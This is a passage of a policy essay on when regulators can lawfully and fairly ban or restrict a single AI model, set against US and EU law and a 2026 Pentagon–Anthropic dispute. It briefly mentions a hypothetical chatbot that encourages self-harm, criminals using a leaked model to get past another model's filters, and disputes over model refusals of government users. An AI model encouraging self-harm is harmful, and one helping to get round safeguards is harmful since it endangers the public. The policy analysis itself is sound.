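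The later article *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on financial analysts. During the block, analysts in Italy published fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their accuracy also fell.

The studies suggest that the block did modest harm to programmers, while the harm to investors is less certain. A similar block today would probably do more harm, because businesses have had over three years to build chatbots into their work. Setting a clear end date and publishing the conditions for the model's return might reduce the harm caused by uncertainty.

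### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues expect shutting down a model to become more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, so hardly anyone had built anything on either. A company may hesitate much longer before withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

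They therefore propose a range of milder restrictions that a developer can combine. The right-hand column applies them to Pip-3:

| What the developer restricts | Examples | Possible use for Pip-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved customers | Block new Pip accounts but keep the hotel company |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Limit each person to a few messages a day |
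| Abilities | Filter replies, shorten the model's memory, restart long conversations | Filter dangerous replies and end conversations after an hour |
| Uses | Forbid risky uses, cut off tools, offer a narrower version | Allow hotel bookings but not companionship |
| The whole model | Take it off the market until independent reviewers approve its return | Switch off Pip-3 everywhere |

A regulator could order the same measures. Restricting Pip-3's uses would stop the companion chatbot and the homework tutor but leave the hotel assistant running. Capping messages would be a poor substitute because a single reply can cause harm.

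These restrictions take preparation, as Anthropic found in June when it could not sort its users by nationality. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to list approved customers in advance and agree on fallbacks, such as a simpler model or human staff, for safety-critical customers.

Limiting access to approved customers can also fail. In one hypothetical case, criminals use a leaked open-weight model to get past another company's filters and obtain instructions for making a dangerous virus. The company decides against keeping the service open for approved customers because the criminals could break into their accounts. It shuts the model down completely, moves safety-critical customers to less capable systems or human operators, and restores access after testing a fix. Milder restrictions are suitable only when the developer can tell dangerous uses from safe ones and keep them separate.

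### Is a ban worthwhile if people can use something else?

A ban on one model can be useful even if people switch to another. If Pip's users move to a companion chatbot that doesn't encourage self-harm, the ban has achieved its purpose. Substitutes make a ban less disruptive for customers, but they don't weaken deterrence much because the developer still loses its sales. Other companies will notice, and may test their own chatbots more carefully before release.

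If bans work well against hosted models but poorly against open-weight ones, the threat of a ban may also encourage a company to publish its weights so that a ban would be harder to enforce. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring tests before publication, when the regulator can still stop the release.

A ban can also give defenders more time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a chance for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. A ban that lets selected defenders keep using the model could extend that chance, but it would help only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the ban ends.

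Commey's model gives a rough estimate of a defender's chance of being ready in time. If defenders need six months on average to put protections in place, and attackers find substitutes for the banned model at the rate in his example, that chance is 42 per cent with a four-month ban and 64 per cent with a one-year ban. Even a permanent ban would raise it only to 68 per cent, because some attackers would find another model first. Helping defenders work faster may therefore do more good than extending the ban.

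A ban moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, even when users can switch to other chatbots. The regulator can also run its Pip-3 tests on competing chatbots. If one encourages self-harm just as often, the regulator has the evidence it needs to act against that one too.

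## When is banning one model lawful and fair?

A regulator with good evidence against Pip-3 could still lose in court. Judges would ask which law allowed the ban, whether the developer had a fair chance to answer, and whether the ban went further than the danger required. In the United States, they might also ask whether it restricted speech. A ban can pass all these tests and still be unfair, because courts give officials a lot of leeway, especially on national security.

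### The chance to answer

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government may not take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", and this protects companies too. To decide how much process is due, courts use a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the company stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much of a burden the safeguard would put on the government.

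A mistaken ban on Pip would cost its developer $10 million a month. The regulator could make a mistake less likely by giving the developer the test conversations and a week to reply. If waiting a week would be too dangerous, the regulator can hold the hearing after the ban. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health officials seize and destroy food they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later.

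The company also needs to see the evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges could still rule on the procedure.

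In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour government approval of models before release and think such a scheme would raise few due process problems. They advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale probably has a stronger claim than one waiting to launch, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6. A foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States may have no due process rights there.

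### How far export controls escape the courts

A company can usually challenge a US agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn decisions that are badly reasoned or lack evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce used against Claude in June, exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review, so Anthropic could not have challenged the order just by arguing that Commerce had weighed the evidence badly.

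Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials clearly exceeded their powers. The second argument is hard to win. Commerce put the textile company Changji Esquel on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour in China, and the company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit rejected its request for an injunction in 2022 because the company had not shown the extreme error such a claim requires.

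An AI developer might do better by arguing that answering a prompt is not an export, but lawyers disagree about that, so it is harder to call the government's reading a clear error. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, so there is also little precedent. A developer may also be able to appeal within the Commerce Department, but the official who hears such appeals runs the bureau that sent the letter.

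Congress had reasons to keep judges out of export decisions, which often depend on secret intelligence and diplomacy. A shipment of missile parts also can't be called back after a trial. These reasons are weaker when an order takes a consumer product away from Americans it never targeted.

### What EU law requires instead

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights as makers of other regulated products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

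A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and to suspend it until the court rules. The court can annul only binding acts, and Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal. A request backed by fines would probably count as binding.

EU courts are also stricter about secret evidence. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the United Nations listed him as a suspected financier of terrorism. The Court of Justice ruled for him in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him. In a second case, in 2013, it held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. An order as vague as the Commerce Department's June letter would probably fail that test. However, each EU country remains responsible for its own national security, so a national government might try to ban a model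 under its own security laws.

The table compares these rules with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a US law that lets agencies bar themselves and their contractors from using risky technology. The Pentagon relied on this law against Anthropic.

| | US export-control letter | US supply-chain exclusion | EU measure against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to respond first | Not required | Yes, unless urgent | At least ten working days, unless urgent |
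| Reasons | No duty to give detailed ones | Written finding that the step is necessary | Exact grounds |
| If urgent | No guaranteed hearing | Response as soon as practicable | Hearing as soon as possible, then prompt review |
| Court challenge | Constitutional claims, or a clear excess of power | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | EU General Court, within about two months |

### Laws that name their target

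The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A statute banning Pip-3 by name would single out its developer without a trial, so the dispute would be over whether the ban was a punishment. To decide, courts ask whether the measure resembles historical punishments such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, whether it serves a legitimate purpose other than punishment, and whether lawmakers meant to punish.

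Two technology companies have lost on this point. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit held in 2018 that the ban protected government networks and did not punish Kaspersky, which could still sell to everyone else. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas reached a similar conclusion about a law that barred agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, or hiring contractors that used that equipment.

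Both laws mainly concerned government purchasing, so they are weak support for a law banning all sales of a model. Companies also sometimes win these challenges. After an accident shut down a nuclear plant in 2000, New York passed a law that stopped the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, from charging customers for the costs of the shutdown. A federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder.

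Setting conditions for a model's return would help a law banning that model survive in court. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal student aid to men who had not registered for the draft. The Court found that the law was not a punishment, partly because the men could become eligible by registering. Similarly, a ban that a developer can end by repairing its model looks less like a penalty than a fixed five-year exclusion.

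An agency order under a general statute is safer still. The bar on attainder is aimed at legislatures, and courts have mostly declined to apply it to agencies. Every company also faces the same test under a general statute, and the agency can lift its order without another vote in Congress. In June 2024, the Commerce Department issued such an order banning sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software nationwide, after sending the company a preliminary decision and considering its reply.

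The statute still has to authorise the ban clearly. Mark and Scher point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. A vague power to "promote AI safety" might not allow an agency to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment protects some computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required an export licence to publish his encryption program. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed that his source code was speech. The ruling did not cover object code, the version written for machines, and it never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people cannot read the way they read source code.

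Outputs are harder to classify as speech. Mark and Scher think text that people create with a model is probably protected, although the model itself has no speech rights. In the 2025 case against Character.AI, the judge was not prepared to decide at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a developer can raise the First Amendment even if its chatbot has no rights.

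Opponents of a ban can argue that it is a prior restraint, a rule that blocks expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts are very suspicious of such rules. A ban on Pip-3 would stop every future conversation with it, including the harmless ones. Supporters can reply that the regulator is removing a defective product and that anyone remains free to express the same ideas elsewhere.

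Mark and Scher think courts would treat limits on releasing a model as an administrative restraint, which is easier to justify than direct censorship, and would allow them if the procedure is sound. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system in 1965, it said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A ban that lasts until the developer proves its model safe would have trouble meeting that standard, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the Supreme Court has not required the same safeguards for permits that don't depend on content.

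The reason for the ban therefore matters a great deal. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court assumed the law affected speech but applied only a moderately strict test, because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, regardless of what they watched or posted. The court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

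A ban on a model that breaks into computers could rest on similar reasoning, because officials would object to what the model does, not the views it expresses. An American developer would answer that the TikTok case depended on control by a foreign adversary. It could also cite a 2020 decision in which a federal judge in California blocked a ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, and the government had little evidence that the ban would address its security concerns.

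Pip would be a harder case because the problem is what it writes. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court considered the conviction of a man who had posed as a nurse online and urged people to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting suicide but not for encouraging or advising it. A judge might treat a commercial chatbot differently from a person, especially if its users are children. Even so, the regulator would be wise to base its case on measured harm to users and a failed safety test rather than ban a topic, because a rule against discussing suicide would also block replies meant to help users.

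### How wide should the order be?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department halted new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Hornbeck, a company that supplied the rigs, was among those that sued. In June a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the order. He thought the department had not explained why a disaster on one rig meant all the others were an immediate danger.

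Three weeks later, the department issued a second moratorium, based on the type of equipment instead of the depth of the water and explained more fully. It lifted this moratorium in October. The judge held the department in contempt for defying his ruling, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2012. So a company that wins because an agency gave poor reasons for an order may soon face a similar order with a better explanation.

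The Hornbeck case favours bans on single models over bans on whole classes, because the regulator has to justify only what it stops. It also suggests that suspending Pip-3 everywhere would be risky if the regulator had not tested the hotel assistant. EU courts would ask more directly whether a milder measure, such as a filter or an age limit, would have been enough.

In the United States, a developer probably won't have much success complaining that its rivals have the same fault. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission order one company to stop an illegal pricing practice before acting against competitors accused of the same thing. Agencies have limited staff and can't act against every company at once. This approach is reasonable for a regulator that intends to deal with the others next, but it also protects one that has no such intention.

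### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 shows how officials might use a safety power against a company they dislike. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Neither announcement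 cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026).

Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, under a broader definition |
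| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When was a hearing due? | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation blocked | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's evidence thin. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company, partly because of its criticism in the press. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before the designation, and the Pentagon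 kept negotiating a contract afterwards.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority saw a real risk, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

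The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority read "manipulate" to include any skilful control, whatever the motive. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that the Act was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that under the majority's reading a company could become a security risk just by enforcing its contract.

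Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest a narrower purpose. The majority's broad reading is especially troubling for AI because every developer shapes what its model will refuse. If that is enough to make a company a risk, officials can treat almost any developer as one.

The courts also disagreed about the value of an early hearing. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but called its interests "primarily financial" (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March and on 3 June refused to reconsider. The majority held that, after this failed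 challenge, Anthropic could not show that the lack of earlier notice had harmed it. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued that a later decision could not make up for the missing process.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on fairness. An official who has publicly condemned a company is unlikely to change his mind three months later, and three months is a long time in the life of an AI model. A late hearing is more useful if someone else decides.

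On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

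### Could officials punish companies they dislike?

The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in choosing its own software, because a commander can't rely on a model that might refuse an order mid-operation. MeriTalk reports that even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to pick another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer also said at the hearing in May that the government could decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But Hegseth's February announcement also barred contractors from business with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military, which the need for reliable weapons does not explain.

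A general power to ban single models would be more tempting to misuse, because it would also affect private customers. Officials could find a real fault in almost any model if they looked hard enough, so they could investigate a critic and leave a friendly company alone. The threat of a ban might by itself make a developer drop a restriction or stop criticising the government, and there would be no order for a court to review.

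The June order against Fable 5 came from a different department, Commerce, and nobody has shown that it was retaliation. But Commerce had published no evidence, so it had no good way to answer people who suspected retaliation. A fair procedure therefore also helps honest officials answer such suspicions.

### When the evidence is dangerous

Officials sometimes have good reasons to act quickly and in secret. Publishing a jailbreak to justify a ban would teach it to everyone, including people who could try it on other models. Advance notice could also give attackers time to use the model, or the developer time to release its weights, before the order arrived.

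Courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A jailbreak that several companies have already found may become public at least as quickly.

Officials can keep a jailbreak secret from the public and still share it with the developer, who already has the model and needs the details to repair it. Intelligence is harder to share, because telling a company that foreign spies have used its model might reveal how officials found out. In that situation, lawyers with security clearance could see the evidence and a judge could examine it in private, while the company received a summary. But the company can't properly rebut evidence it hasn't seen. In the TikTok case, Justice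 Neil Gorsuch said he was glad that the court had not considered classified evidence withheld from the company.

A law could allow a fast order and still make it hard to abuse:

- The regulator gives the developer written reasons on the first day, with the dangerous details in a sealed annex. It publishes a short summary and the severity of the fault.
- A judge reviews the evidence within 14 days, or the order lapses. This is the usual limit for a temporary restraining order that a US federal court issues without notice to the other side. Later renewals could follow the rules for expiring orders that Perez proposes.
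- Testers who answer to neither the regulator nor the developer repeat the test on the banned model and its main competitors. If a competitor fails too, the regulator has to act against it or explain publicly why not.
- Officials who negotiate contracts with AI companies have no part in the decision.
- The regulator publishes the full record once the fault is fixed, except for details that would still help an attacker.

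Testing competing models would do the most to prevent selective bans, because it would give a court results to compare. It would also take little extra work, since the regulator has already written the test. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by 26 June and explain why the eight other models that Anthropic says could reproduce the exploit were still on sale.
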